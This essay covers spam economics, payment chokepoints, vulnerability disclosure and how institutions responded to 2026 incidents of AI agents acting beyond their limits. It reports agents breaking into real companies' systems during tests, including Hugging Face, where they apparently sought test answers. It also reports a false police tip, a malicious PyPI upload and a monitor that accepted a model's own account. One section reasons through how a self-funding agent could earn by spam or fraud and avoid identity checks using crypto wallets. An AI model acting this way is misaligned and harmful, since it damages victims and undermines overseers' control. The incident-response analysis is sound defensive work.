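Spammers don't publish financial accounts, so for years nobody outside the trade knew how much spam earned. Kanich and colleagues measured it by infiltrating the Storm botnet. Its operators sent orders from a few master servers through a layer of hijacked machines, called proxies, to the machines that sent the spam. The researchers infected eight of their own virtual machines, which became proxies. As orders passed through these proxies, the researchers replaced the links in the spam with links to their own copies of the spammers' websites.

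The copied sites took no card numbers and installed nothing harmful. Storm would have sent the spam anyway, so the researchers argued that no recipient was worse off. They counted a sale when a visitor to the copied pharmacy reached the purchase page.

In 26 days Storm sent almost 350 million of the altered pharmacy messages, and 28 people tried to buy, about one attempted purchase for every 12.5 million messages. The orders came to $2,731.88, an average of just under $100, and all but one were for male-enhancement products.

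Extrapolating from about 1.5 per cent of Storm's machines, the researchers estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign took in about $7,000 a day and would have taken in $3.5 million a year if it never paused. The sender would probably keep half and the pharmacy's operators the rest.

At the market price of just under $80 per million messages, sending this spam would have cost more than $25,000, roughly ten times the sales it generated. Kanich and colleagues concluded that Storm's owners were probably advertising for themselves, using machines they had already hijacked. They also thought the profit margin might be thin enough that new defences could hurt the business. They warned strongly against applying their sales rate to other spam, since it came from one botnet and a handful of buyers.

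### Three banks

If the margin was thin, defenders could do the most damage by taking away whatever spammers would find hardest to replace. In *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for it by following spam from the message to the delivered parcel. They collected nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010. About 365 million led to shops selling medicines, counterfeit luxury goods or pirated software. The researchers sorted these shops into 45 sales programmes, which ran the shops, shipped the goods, took the payments and paid spammers a commission, typically 30 to 50 per cent of each sale.

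The team then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorised 76 of them, and 56 were charged. The sellers delivered all but seven of those 56 orders.

When a customer pays by card, their bank sends the money through a network such as Visa to the seller's bank, known as the acquiring bank. A seller can't take cards unless an acquiring bank accepts it as a customer. The researchers arranged with their card issuer to see which bank received each payment. They found 13 banks. Three of them, in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St Kitts and Nevis, handled payment for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

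That percentage is weighted by how much spam advertised each programme, and is based on the assumption that a programme used the same bank for all its shops. The purchases matched that assumption, with two exceptions. The percentage covers the three kinds of goods the team studied and leaves out spam that spreads malware or steals passwords.

Levchenko and colleagues compared the banks with the other things a spam shop needs:

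| What the shop needs | Supply in 2011 | Cost of a replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Domain name | About 900 registrars for the main domain endings | Under $1 in bulk |
| Web hosting | Thousands of companies and millions of hijacked machines | From $30 a month |
| Card payments | Few banks willing to take risky sellers | Days or weeks of checks, plus set-up fees |

They proposed that American banks refuse certain kinds of card payment to the acquiring banks that served spammers. A few test purchases could update the list of these banks faster than sellers could find new ones. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) cautioned that closing three banks would not end spam, because spammers had recovered from major setbacks before.

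### What happened when the payments stopped

Within months, card companies and brand owners began trying something similar. Visa tightened its rules for risky sellers in June 2011. If a site sold counterfeits of a company's goods, the company could make a test purchase and complain to the card network, which then traced the seller's bank and told it to act or face fines.

McCoy and colleagues tracked the effects by placing 676 orders with 40 programmes over about two years. Sellers usually stopped using an account within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what the researchers found when they ordered again after a seller had dropped an account. Sellers in neither column stayed with the same bank.

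| Accounts that went out of use | Seller had moved to another bank | No later order succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Software, no complaint (44) | 41% | 18% |
| Software, after a complaint (16) | 50% | 38% |
| Medicines, no complaint (141) | 47% | 18% |
| Medicines, after a complaint (32) | 78% | 13% |

The complaints closed many software sellers but no more pharmacies than would have closed anyway, though the numbers are small. Persistence seems to explain the difference. From November 2011 one large software maker complained about every programme it could find, then about each new account those programmes opened, until even banks that accepted risky customers had no reason to take them. A participant in a Russian-language forum soon wrote that all the software programmes had closed, but at least two kept their banks by dropping the complaining company's products, since only the owner of a brand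 could complain about it.

Most of the pharmacies moved to other banks, but moving was expensive. Banks commonly held back 10 per cent of a risky seller's income for three to six months, and a seller that lost its account could lose that money, sometimes more than $1 million. One pharmacy advertiser complained that Visa was "burning us with napalm".

Sellers also learned to disguise their card payments. In 2010 nearly 90 per cent of the pharmacies' card payments carried the correct code for medicines. By the last two months of the study, about 70 per cent carried a false code, such as the one for cosmetics or groceries. A software seller took payments through the account of a Spanish car rental agency. Others tried PayPal and Bitcoin, apparently with little success. Park (2016), in *Active Data Collection Techniques to Understand Online Scammers and Cybercriminals*, found that pressure on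 payments also limited services that flood websites with traffic for a fee.

### Fraud tailored to the victim

The pharmacies needed card payments because their customers were willing shoppers who would go elsewhere if paying was awkward. But a scammer can talk a victim through an awkward payment, such as a cryptocurrency transfer. CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026) puts reported losses involving cryptocurrency at $11.3 billion, up from $9.2 billion the year before. That is more than half of the $20.877 billion in losses reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2025.

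Visa can't fine anybody over a cryptocurrency payment, and the victim can't dispute it with a bank. But most victims first have to buy the currency from an exchange or a cash machine, and the operator can delay a suspicious purchase or warn the buyer. The chokepoint has therefore moved to these businesses, but defenders don't yet have firm control over it. CU Times reports that losses through cryptocurrency cash machines rose from $246 million to $389 million in a year.

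The 2025 report was also the first in which the FBI counted fraud involving AI. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) reports 22,364 such complaints and $893 million in losses, about 2 per cent of all complaints and 4 per cent of all losses. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) lists fake social media profiles, cloned voices and forged identity documents among the uses of AI the FBI described.

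The average loss was about $40,000 in complaints involving AI and about $21,000 across all complaints. The mix of crimes explains at least part of the difference, though AI may also make fraud more persuasive. According to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*, $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams, which take large sums with or without AI. The FBI acknowledges that total AI losses may be higher, since victims often can't tell whether a model wrote the messages.

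These figures cover only reported frauds that succeeded. They leave out attempts that a filter or a bank stopped, so they can't show whether defences built for bulk fraud also work against tailored fraud. HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025* gives 1,008,597 complaints for 2025, up from 859,532 in 2024.

Break-even success rates suggest where tailoring is likely to appear first. A campaign breaks even when its success rate equals the cost of contacting one target divided by the gain from one success. The table uses Storm's figures for pills and the average reported cryptocurrency loss of about $62,000, and assumes that the sender keeps half the money in each case. The costs of tailored approaches are invented.

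| Approach | Cost per person approached | Gain per success | Successes needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills, bulk spam at the market price | $0.00008 | $49 | 1 in 610,000 |
| Pills, message written for each reader | $0.01 | $49 | 1 in 4,900 |
| Investment fraud, message written for each reader | $0.01 | $31,000 | 1 in 3.1 million |
| Investment fraud, long correspondence | $5 | $31,000 | 1 in 6,200 |

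The Storm botnet's spam actually produced one sale per 12.5 million emails. Tailoring the emails would have to raise that rate about 2,500-fold to pay for itself when selling pills, but only about fourfold when stealing someone's savings.

Defences that add a little to the cost of each message, such as blocklists and more expensive accounts, therefore hurt bulk spam much more than tailored fraud. Adding a cent per message would ruin the pill seller, while the investment fraudster writing to each reader would need one success in 1.6 million messages instead of one in 3.1 million to break even. Measures that stop the transfer, such as a bank holding first payments to new recipients or closing mule accounts, do much more because they remove the gain.

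### What an agent would have to pay for

An agent that supported itself by selling pills by email would need to send about 350 million messages to keep one copy of itself running for a month, and it would be on every blocklist long before it had sent them. The researchers' part of the Storm botnet sent that many in 26 days, and half of the resulting sales comes to $1,366. That is near the top of the $720 to $1,440 a month that Air and colleagues gave for renting the GPU that runs a small self-copying model. One investment fraud of average size would pay the same rent for nearly two years.

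The agent would still have to collect the money. Bank accounts and accounts at most large cryptocurrency exchanges require an identity. A cryptocurrency wallet doesn't, and some hosting companies accept cryptocurrency, so a capable agent might manage without a bank. It would then be exposed only when the victim buys the currency and when the agent rents its machines.

Account checks can also fail, as when Anthropic's Mythos 5 could not buy a phone number but still got its malicious package onto PyPI.

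Pressure on income does nothing against an agent whose goal isn't money. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were apparently after the answers to a test, and OpenAI was paying for their computing, so there was no income for a bank to freeze. Filtering depends less on motive. For example, the Philadelphia police's spam filter caught a false tip from an agent that stood to gain nothing by sending it.

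Financial pressure could still work on the companies that run such agents. Visa threatened the pharmacies' banks with fines, rather than pursuing each pharmacy, and left the banks to decide which customers were worth the risk. A law or contract could similarly make an AI developer pay for its agents' break-ins, which would give it a reason to watch them more closely. But identifying the responsible company would be harder than it was in the card system. A brand owner could identify a seller's bank by buying something for a few tens of dollars, while a company that finds an unknown agent in its systems has no equally simple way to learn whose it is.

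### When some automated visitors are customers

Websites have long suspected automated visitors and asked them to prove that they are human. This was always crude, because many automated visitors do no harm. At the copied pharmacy in the Storm study, crawlers (programs that fetch web pages automatically) came from about 10 per cent of the internet addresses but made 87 per cent of the page requests. Kanich and colleagues believed many of these crawlers belonged to other researchers and security companies examining the spam. Almost 30 per cent of the crawlers' visits came within 20 seconds of the order to send the spam, while only 10 per cent of people clicked immediately.

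Blocking all automation now also turns away business. People use AI agents to compare prices, make bookings and buy things, and programmers' agents routinely download software. A site that wants this business has to decide which agents to admit and what each may do.

Allowing legitimate shopping agents makes fraud scoring less reliable, because several of its warning signs also describe these agents. If one company's agents shop for thousands of customers, a store will see thousands of accounts connect from the same few machines and fill in forms within seconds, without pausing. Exempting that company's agents would carry the same risk as exempting approved agents from detection rules inside a firm. It may be safer to score each purchase on details such as a new delivery address or an unusually large order, and to hold the agent's operator responsible for the rest.

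Demanding identification from everybody would keep out many agents, but it can also drive away real customers, as the illegal pharmacies found. In early 2012 one programme began to require photo identification from new customers to keep out undercover buyers. One of its advertisers complained that new customers cancelled as soon as they heard of the rule, and another that only about 10 per cent of his orders were going through. The pharmacies' customers had special reasons to stay anonymous, so an honest shop would probably lose fewer.

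## Reporting, warning and shared fixes

A bank that stops a fraudulent transfer mainly protects its own customer. The computer emergency response teams formed after the Morris worm also tried to protect everyone else, by sharing what one victim had learned. The system that grew out of their work works best for flaws in widely used software. Only some of its steps apply to incidents involving AI agents.

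### One flaw, from finder to patch

In early 2008 the American security researcher Dan Kaminsky found a flaw in the domain name system, which translates website names into network addresses. Internet providers and companies run servers that look up addresses for their users and store the answers for a while. An attacker who planted a false answer in such a server could send all its users to a fake copy of their bank's website. The false answer had to arrive before the real one and carry the same number as the question, out of 65,536 possible numbers. If the real answer arrived first, the attacker normally had to wait until it expired before trying again. Kaminsky found that an attacker could try again immediately by asking for made-up names under the same domain and including an address for the whole domain in the forged replies.

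The weakness was in the design, so nearly every maker's version of this software had it. Kaminsky told Paul Vixie, who had long worked on the most widely used program, and 16 engineers met at Microsoft in March to agree on a repair. The original CERT in Pittsburgh, now called the CERT Coordination Center, brought in the other makers. A coordinator is useful when the person who finds a flaw does not know whom to contact, or when a maker ignores the report. It also helps makers release their patches on the same day, so that the first patch does not reveal the flaw in everyone else's product.

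The flaw received the number CVE-2008-1447. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public list that began in 1999 so that companies discussing a flaw could be sure they meant the same one. MITRE, a non-profit organisation, runs the list with US government funding, and hundreds of organisations, including software makers, can also issue numbers.

On 8 July the makers released their patches together, and CERT published an advisory. A patched server also sent each question from a randomly chosen port, and the reply had to come back to the same port. This raised the number of combinations an attacker had to guess to:

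65,536 × about 64,000 ports ≈ 4.2 billion

Kaminsky had asked other researchers to keep quiet about the details for a month. The details leaked after 13 days, and attack code followed almost at once. By then anyone could test a server on Kaminsky's website. Austria's national CERT measured the country's servers about two weeks after the patch came out and found more than two-thirds still unpatched.

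The procedure is much the same today, but there is more pressure on makers to release fixes and on users to install them. The CERT Coordination Center normally publishes a flaw 45 days after it first contacts the maker, whether or not a patch is ready. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) lists flaws that attackers are already using and gives federal agencies deadlines for fixing them. Many companies also publish a vulnerability disclosure policy. According to Legal 500's *Responding To AI-Driven Cyber Incidents* (2026), a good policy defines what testing the company allows, where to report flaws, how long both sides will wait before publishing, and which researchers the company promises not to take legal action against. It warns against reflexive legal threats, which deter people who report in good faith.

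Legal 500 expects more reports of software flaws because AI tools find them faster. But Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has warned that finding flaws can make an organisation less secure if it has no process for ranking and fixing them, according to Digital Watch's *UK's NCSC urges caution on using AI to detect software vulnerabilities*.

### Why people take part

Reporting flaws works because many users share the same flaw, so one repair protects everyone who installs it, most of whom did nothing to find the flaw. Finders get credit and sometimes money, and makers would rather hear from a researcher than from an attacker's victims. Victims also benefit from reporting, since they can learn of a repair that someone else has already worked out.

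The incentives are weaker for reporting a break-in than for reporting a flaw. A company that admits to one may lose customers, and if the cause was its own weak password, nobody can send it a patch in return. Governments have therefore made some of these reports compulsory. Slides from a workshop in May 2026, NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), keep the two activities apart. Information sharing is a continuing exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society, while incident reporting is a formal notification to an official body. (NIST is the US National Institute of Standards and Technology.)

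### An AI agent incident, taken through the same steps

During a test, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 was supposed to attack a fictional company but attacked a real one with the same name. Kaminsky could find his flaw by studying software that anyone could obtain, but the evidence of what Opus 4.7 did was split between two companies. Anthropic held the transcripts, which record the agent's commands and much of its reasoning, and the victim held the logs of what those commands did to its machines. The victim had not noticed the attack, so it had nothing to report until Anthropic searched the transcripts.

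Hugging Face, the victim, had logs of the activity but could not tell whose agents were responsible. Neither company understood the whole incident until they compared stolen credentials.

Companies also typically delete their logs after 90 days, according to a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, writing in TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* Where the delays of 2026 lasted longer than that, victims could have lost the evidence from the first day. CERT-In now recommends keeping logs for at least 180 days.

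| Incident | Time until the news came out | Logs kept 90 days | Logs kept 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| False tip to Philadelphia police | 81 days | 9 days left | 99 days left |
| Australian health portal | 84 days | 6 days left | 96 days left |
| Three companies entered by Gemini | About four months | Gone | About two months left |
| Break-in by an early Opus 4.6, January | Found in August | Gone | Gone |

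The person who finds a flaw in ordinary software is usually not its maker, and can set a deadline for a fix by threatening to publish. When an agent goes astray, its developer is often the one who finds out, so nobody outside the company can set a deadline. The developer also has reasons to delay warning others. Legal 500 notes that such an incident may make the developer liable as well as the organisation whose data leaked, and that prompts, model versions and messages between agents may become evidence.

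The public record shows little deliberate delay. Anthropic began contacting victims within days of finding the first break-ins, and told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it. Most of the lost time came before Anthropic started looking for incidents. TechRadar reports that Google took roughly four months to confirm the Gemini break-ins, but it is unclear when Google learned of them. This is weak evidence of good behaviour, because the record would not include an incident that a developer had successfully hidden.

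The coordinator's step has worked best in India, where several AI companies reported to CERT-In. It could see that the companies' agents had got in by similar routes, which no single developer could have noticed. Elsewhere, developers mostly wrote to victims themselves, and Anthropic could not at first reach one victim.

CVE numbers cover only part of an incident. The agents that took over OpenAI's package server used a flaw in another company's product. OpenAI reported the flaw to the maker, so a rogue agent's discovery entered the ordinary reporting system and could lead to a patch for every customer. A password that a company leaves in its own public code gets no CVE number because it isn't a flaw in a product, and the agent's behaviour doesn't get one either.

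### No patch for a tendency

The comparison with malware fails most clearly on patches. A developer can cut a test environment off from the internet, which is as definite a fix as any patch. It can also train the model to keep within its instructions, but training changes how often the model breaks them and can't guarantee that it never will.

It is also hard to check whether the training worked. An engineer can test a patched server by sending it the message that used to break it. A model may behave well on one replay of an incident and badly on the next. If a model misbehaves in a share *p* of runs, the chance that *n* runs in a row are clean is:

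(1 − p)ⁿ

In AISI's exercise, agents went out of bounds in 10 of 122 runs, or 8.2 per cent. If a repair had no effect, the chance of 35 clean runs in a row would be 0.918³⁵, or about 5 per cent, so 35 clean runs would be fair evidence that it had some effect. In Anthropic's first review, six of 141,006 runs contained a break-in, or one in 23,500, so the same standard would require about 70,000 clean runs. Both calculations assume that the runs are independent and repeat the old conditions, and passing the test would show only that the rate had fallen.

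Unlike a software maker, a developer that runs its own model can switch every customer to an improved version without waiting for anyone to install it, so the problem that the Austrian CERT measured disappears. The problem is worse with an open-weight model than with ordinary software, because old copies keep working and an attacker has no reason to update.

The CERT Coordination Center has already applied its procedure to model behaviour. In April 2025 it published a note on two ways of wording requests that got past the safety rules of several companies' chatbots. As in 2008, one finding applied to many products, but each company had to change its own system, and a reworded request might get past the rules again.

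### Warnings when every victim has a different hole

A software advisory lists which versions are vulnerable and which are safe. CERT-In could not issue one like that in October, because the agents had used keys and permissions that each victim had set up, and cancelling one company's exposed key does not protect any other company.

ETV Bharat's *CERT-In Warns of AI Agents Accessing Indian Firms' Systems, Confidential Data* (2026) reports that CERT-In advised organisations to search their code for exposed keys, including old versions, because deleting a key from the current file leaves it in the history. They should replace every key they find and check from outside that the repair worked. They should also close forgotten test interfaces, take administrators' control panels off the internet, and test what an anonymous visitor can read or change. Alarms should respond within seconds to bursts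 of requests and bulk reading. After a confirmed entry, an organisation should assume that the intruder is still inside until an investigation shows otherwise, and expect another attempt within days or weeks.

This is far more work than installing a patch, and every organisation has to do it separately. Some of this work can be centralised. GitHub, where many programmers store their code, searches public projects for keys in recognisable formats and alerts the companies that issued them so they can cancel the keys. That protects owners who never read an advisory. This scanning can't help with a cloud account whose permissions are too broad, since only the owner knows what the account is for.

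### What institutions have built

Institutions began preparing for AI incidents well before 2026, but mostly for attacks on AI systems. Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, the home of the original CERT, set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023 to handle flaws in AI software and attacks on it. In January 2025 CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook*, which explains what companies can voluntarily tell the agency about such flaws and attacks and what the agency will do with the information. The playbook drew on two 2024 exercises in which officials and companies talked through an invented incident.

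In the May talk *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents*, NIST scientist Nelson (2026) observed that the working definition NIST shares with the playbook covers an AI system as the victim or target. That leaves out a rogue agent, which is the intruder. Japan's AI Safety Institute identified a related gap, arguing that existing response frameworks don't deal adequately with decisions whose reasons nobody can observe or with behaviour nobody can control. Responders who can't tell how far an incident extends may shut down far more than they need to.

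Advice on agents themselves followed in May 2026, when cybersecurity agencies from five countries, led by Australia's, published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026). It tells organisations to plan for what could go wrong and to consider whether a less risky tool would do the job. The NCSC added interim advice on 20 August, after the summer's incidents. It said organisations should limit what agents can reach, watch them, and be able to shut them down immediately (MLex, *Growing agentic AI risks prompt UK cyber agency warning*, 2026). They should also not rely solely on a model's built-in safeguards (SC Magazine UK, *UK NCSC urges caution with autonomous AI agents*). The advice is mainly for organisations that build environments for agents, DIGIT notes, and the NCSC intends to replace it with formal guidance.

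CERT-In warned about AI-assisted attacks in April, without reporting any specific incident, according to OECD's *India's CERT-In Issues High-Severity Warning on AI-Driven Cyber Threats* (2026). On 25 May, CERT-In (2026) issued a blueprint setting out the baseline measures. Its October advisory also gave instructions to the laboratories. According to NDTV, developers should block all network connections from a test except those it needs, give agents fake credentials instead of real ones, monitor them live, and promptly tell both CERT-In and the victim if an agent touches a real system.

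### The American key practices

On 16 October 2026, NIST, CISA and the National Security Agency published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*. "Super intelligence" here means AI. An executive order had told federal agencies to use the new term, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The document's ten voluntary practices follow the order in which an organisation would prepare for an incident, detect it, respond, recover and report.

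The agencies define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits its operator set, and a near-miss as an event that could easily have become one. An ordinary security incident is defined by its target, whereas in a control incident the AI system is the source. The harm need not involve computers, since an agent might make an unauthorised payment or move machinery.

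Several of the practices address failures seen that summer. They advise developers to assume that agents will often find and exploit mistakes in their surroundings, and to tell agents plainly what is off limits. Pinsent Masons reports that before its own July incident, AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access without explicitly telling them what they must not do there. Once AISI noticed the activity, it declared an incident, ended the tests and quarantined the environments.

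National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* recommends that, after an incident, investigators have people check the key facts and cross-check them with models from outside the family involved. This would guard against a monitor accepting a model's own account, as one of Anthropic's did. Before restarting, a developer should replay the incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. If the incident happened during training, the recovery must not make later misbehaviour harder to detect, because a model penalised only when a monitor catches it could learn to avoid the monitor.

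The agencies want developers to notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including companies it only passed through, and to share timelines and transcripts with the victims' responders. The responders could then compare these records with their own logs. The agencies also want developers to open a channel where outsiders can report suspicious logs. This would have helped Hugging Face in July, but only if it had guessed which laboratories to contact.

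### The complaint that victims were left out

Mitiga's co-founder objects that the agencies wrote for the handful of laboratories and not for the organisations their agents reach. According to TechRadar, four laboratories disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October, and about half involved an outside party. None of those outside parties was training or testing an agent at the time. The agencies also tell each laboratory to cancel the credentials it controls, which leaves the victim to find and cancel the rest.

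This is fair about the intended readers. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes CISA as aiming the guidance particularly at agents that are not yet public and have reduced safeguards. But the article's remedy mostly serves a different group, because much of its list of ten changes, such as keeping an inventory of agents and limiting their credentials, concerns agents that a company has deployed itself. Hugging Face and the Philadelphia police had no such agent to list. The suggestions that would help them are to keep logs longer, be easy for a laboratory to contact, and report the intrusion. CERT-In published much of the practical advice for victims a day before the American document appeared. Mitiga sells incident response, which may explain some of the emphasis.

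The agencies' definition excludes actions caused by prompt injection or a deliberately sabotaged model, because an adversary instructed the agent. Another objection to the definition came from a specialist at the identity-security company BeyondTrust, who argued in a sponsored article summarised by Lebanon24 that responders rarely know an agent's intention during an incident, though they know which credentials it used and what it did. The exclusion makes sense for a laboratory asking why its model strayed, but it is of little use to a victim, who has to cancel the same keys in either case.

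The agencies' later plans partly address these complaints. On 2 November NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report that lists future work on information sharing and on the responsibilities of developers, deployers and users. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* adds that NIST may split its main incident-response handbook into one part for cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems and another for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Participants in the workshop behind the report had asked for common report formats and clearer notification terms in contracts, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. These efforts have not yet produced guidance for a small company on what to do after a stranger's agent has accessed its database.

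### Duties that start when somebody notices

Indian organisations must report an incident to CERT-In within six hours of noticing it. The organisations whose systems the laboratories' agents entered never noticed, so their six hours began only when a developer told somebody. CERT-In recommends but does not require that developers report promptly.

American reporting rules are more scattered. A utility may have to report a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definition, according to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization*. Since January 2026, California has required developers of the most powerful models to report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days of discovery. The state's definition focuses on death, injury and catastrophic risk, so an incident in which an agent reads a company's business records would probably not qualify. In Europe,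 companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models within five days of learning of it.

All these deadlines start at discovery, so they discourage a developer from withholding what it knows. But they don't require it to search old test records, and a developer can avoid having to report by never searching. The American key practices do call for monitoring and for keeping the records an investigation would need, though these practices are voluntary.

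Joint exercises are further behind. The key practices recommend drills, and NIST's November road map mentioned tabletop exercises as something its planned community of experts could run. CISA held its exercises in 2024, before the incidents that would now make the best scenarios. In a useful drill, a hospital would call an AI laboratory at the weekend with an IP address and a time, and the organisers would measure how long the laboratory took to say whether the visitor was one of its agents.

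### Twelve days and three months

American officials agreed to create CERT 12 days after the Morris worm, while the American guidance on agents came 92 days after Hugging Face disclosed its break-in. The two responses look less different when the full sequence of events is set out for each.

| Starting point | What followed | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Release of the Morris worm, 2 November 1988 | Agreement to create CERT | 12 |
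| | Public announcement of CERT | 34 |
| | Energy Department's own team opens | 91 |
| | NIST's first incident-response handbook, 1991 | Over two years |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July 2026 | Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem | 11 |
| | UK interim advice | 35 |
| | CERT-In's advisory | 91 |
| | American key practices | 92 |

The headline comparison compares a decision with a finished document. Nelson's history of NIST's handbooks dates the earliest to 1991, so the agencies of 2026 produced a document much faster. In 1988 a new body had to be founded, which took 12 days, whereas in 2026 the agencies and the AI incident team in Pittsburgh already existed. Industry was also quick. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) appeared on 27 July with a checklist of actions for that week, month and quarter. The alliance says hundreds of security chiefs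 reviewed it.

The starting points differ too. Administrators noticed the Morris worm within hours, so its release and discovery dates are practically the same. The earliest known break-in by a laboratory's agent took place in January 2026, about nine months before the American guidance. The agencies also had a head start that the 92-day figure doesn't include. Raunak and Cihon (2026) presented the government's plans for AI incident response in *AI Incident Management* at the May workshop, two months before Hugging Face's disclosure.

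Neither figure shows whether the help arrived in time or whether anyone acted on it. CERT existed well before the WANK worm struck in October 1989. In 2026, an Anthropic model sent its false tip to the Philadelphia police two days after Hugging Face's disclosure, and AISI discovered its own agents' activity ten days after that. The most useful early response came from another laboratory, Anthropic, which began searching its old test runs a week after Hugging Face published.
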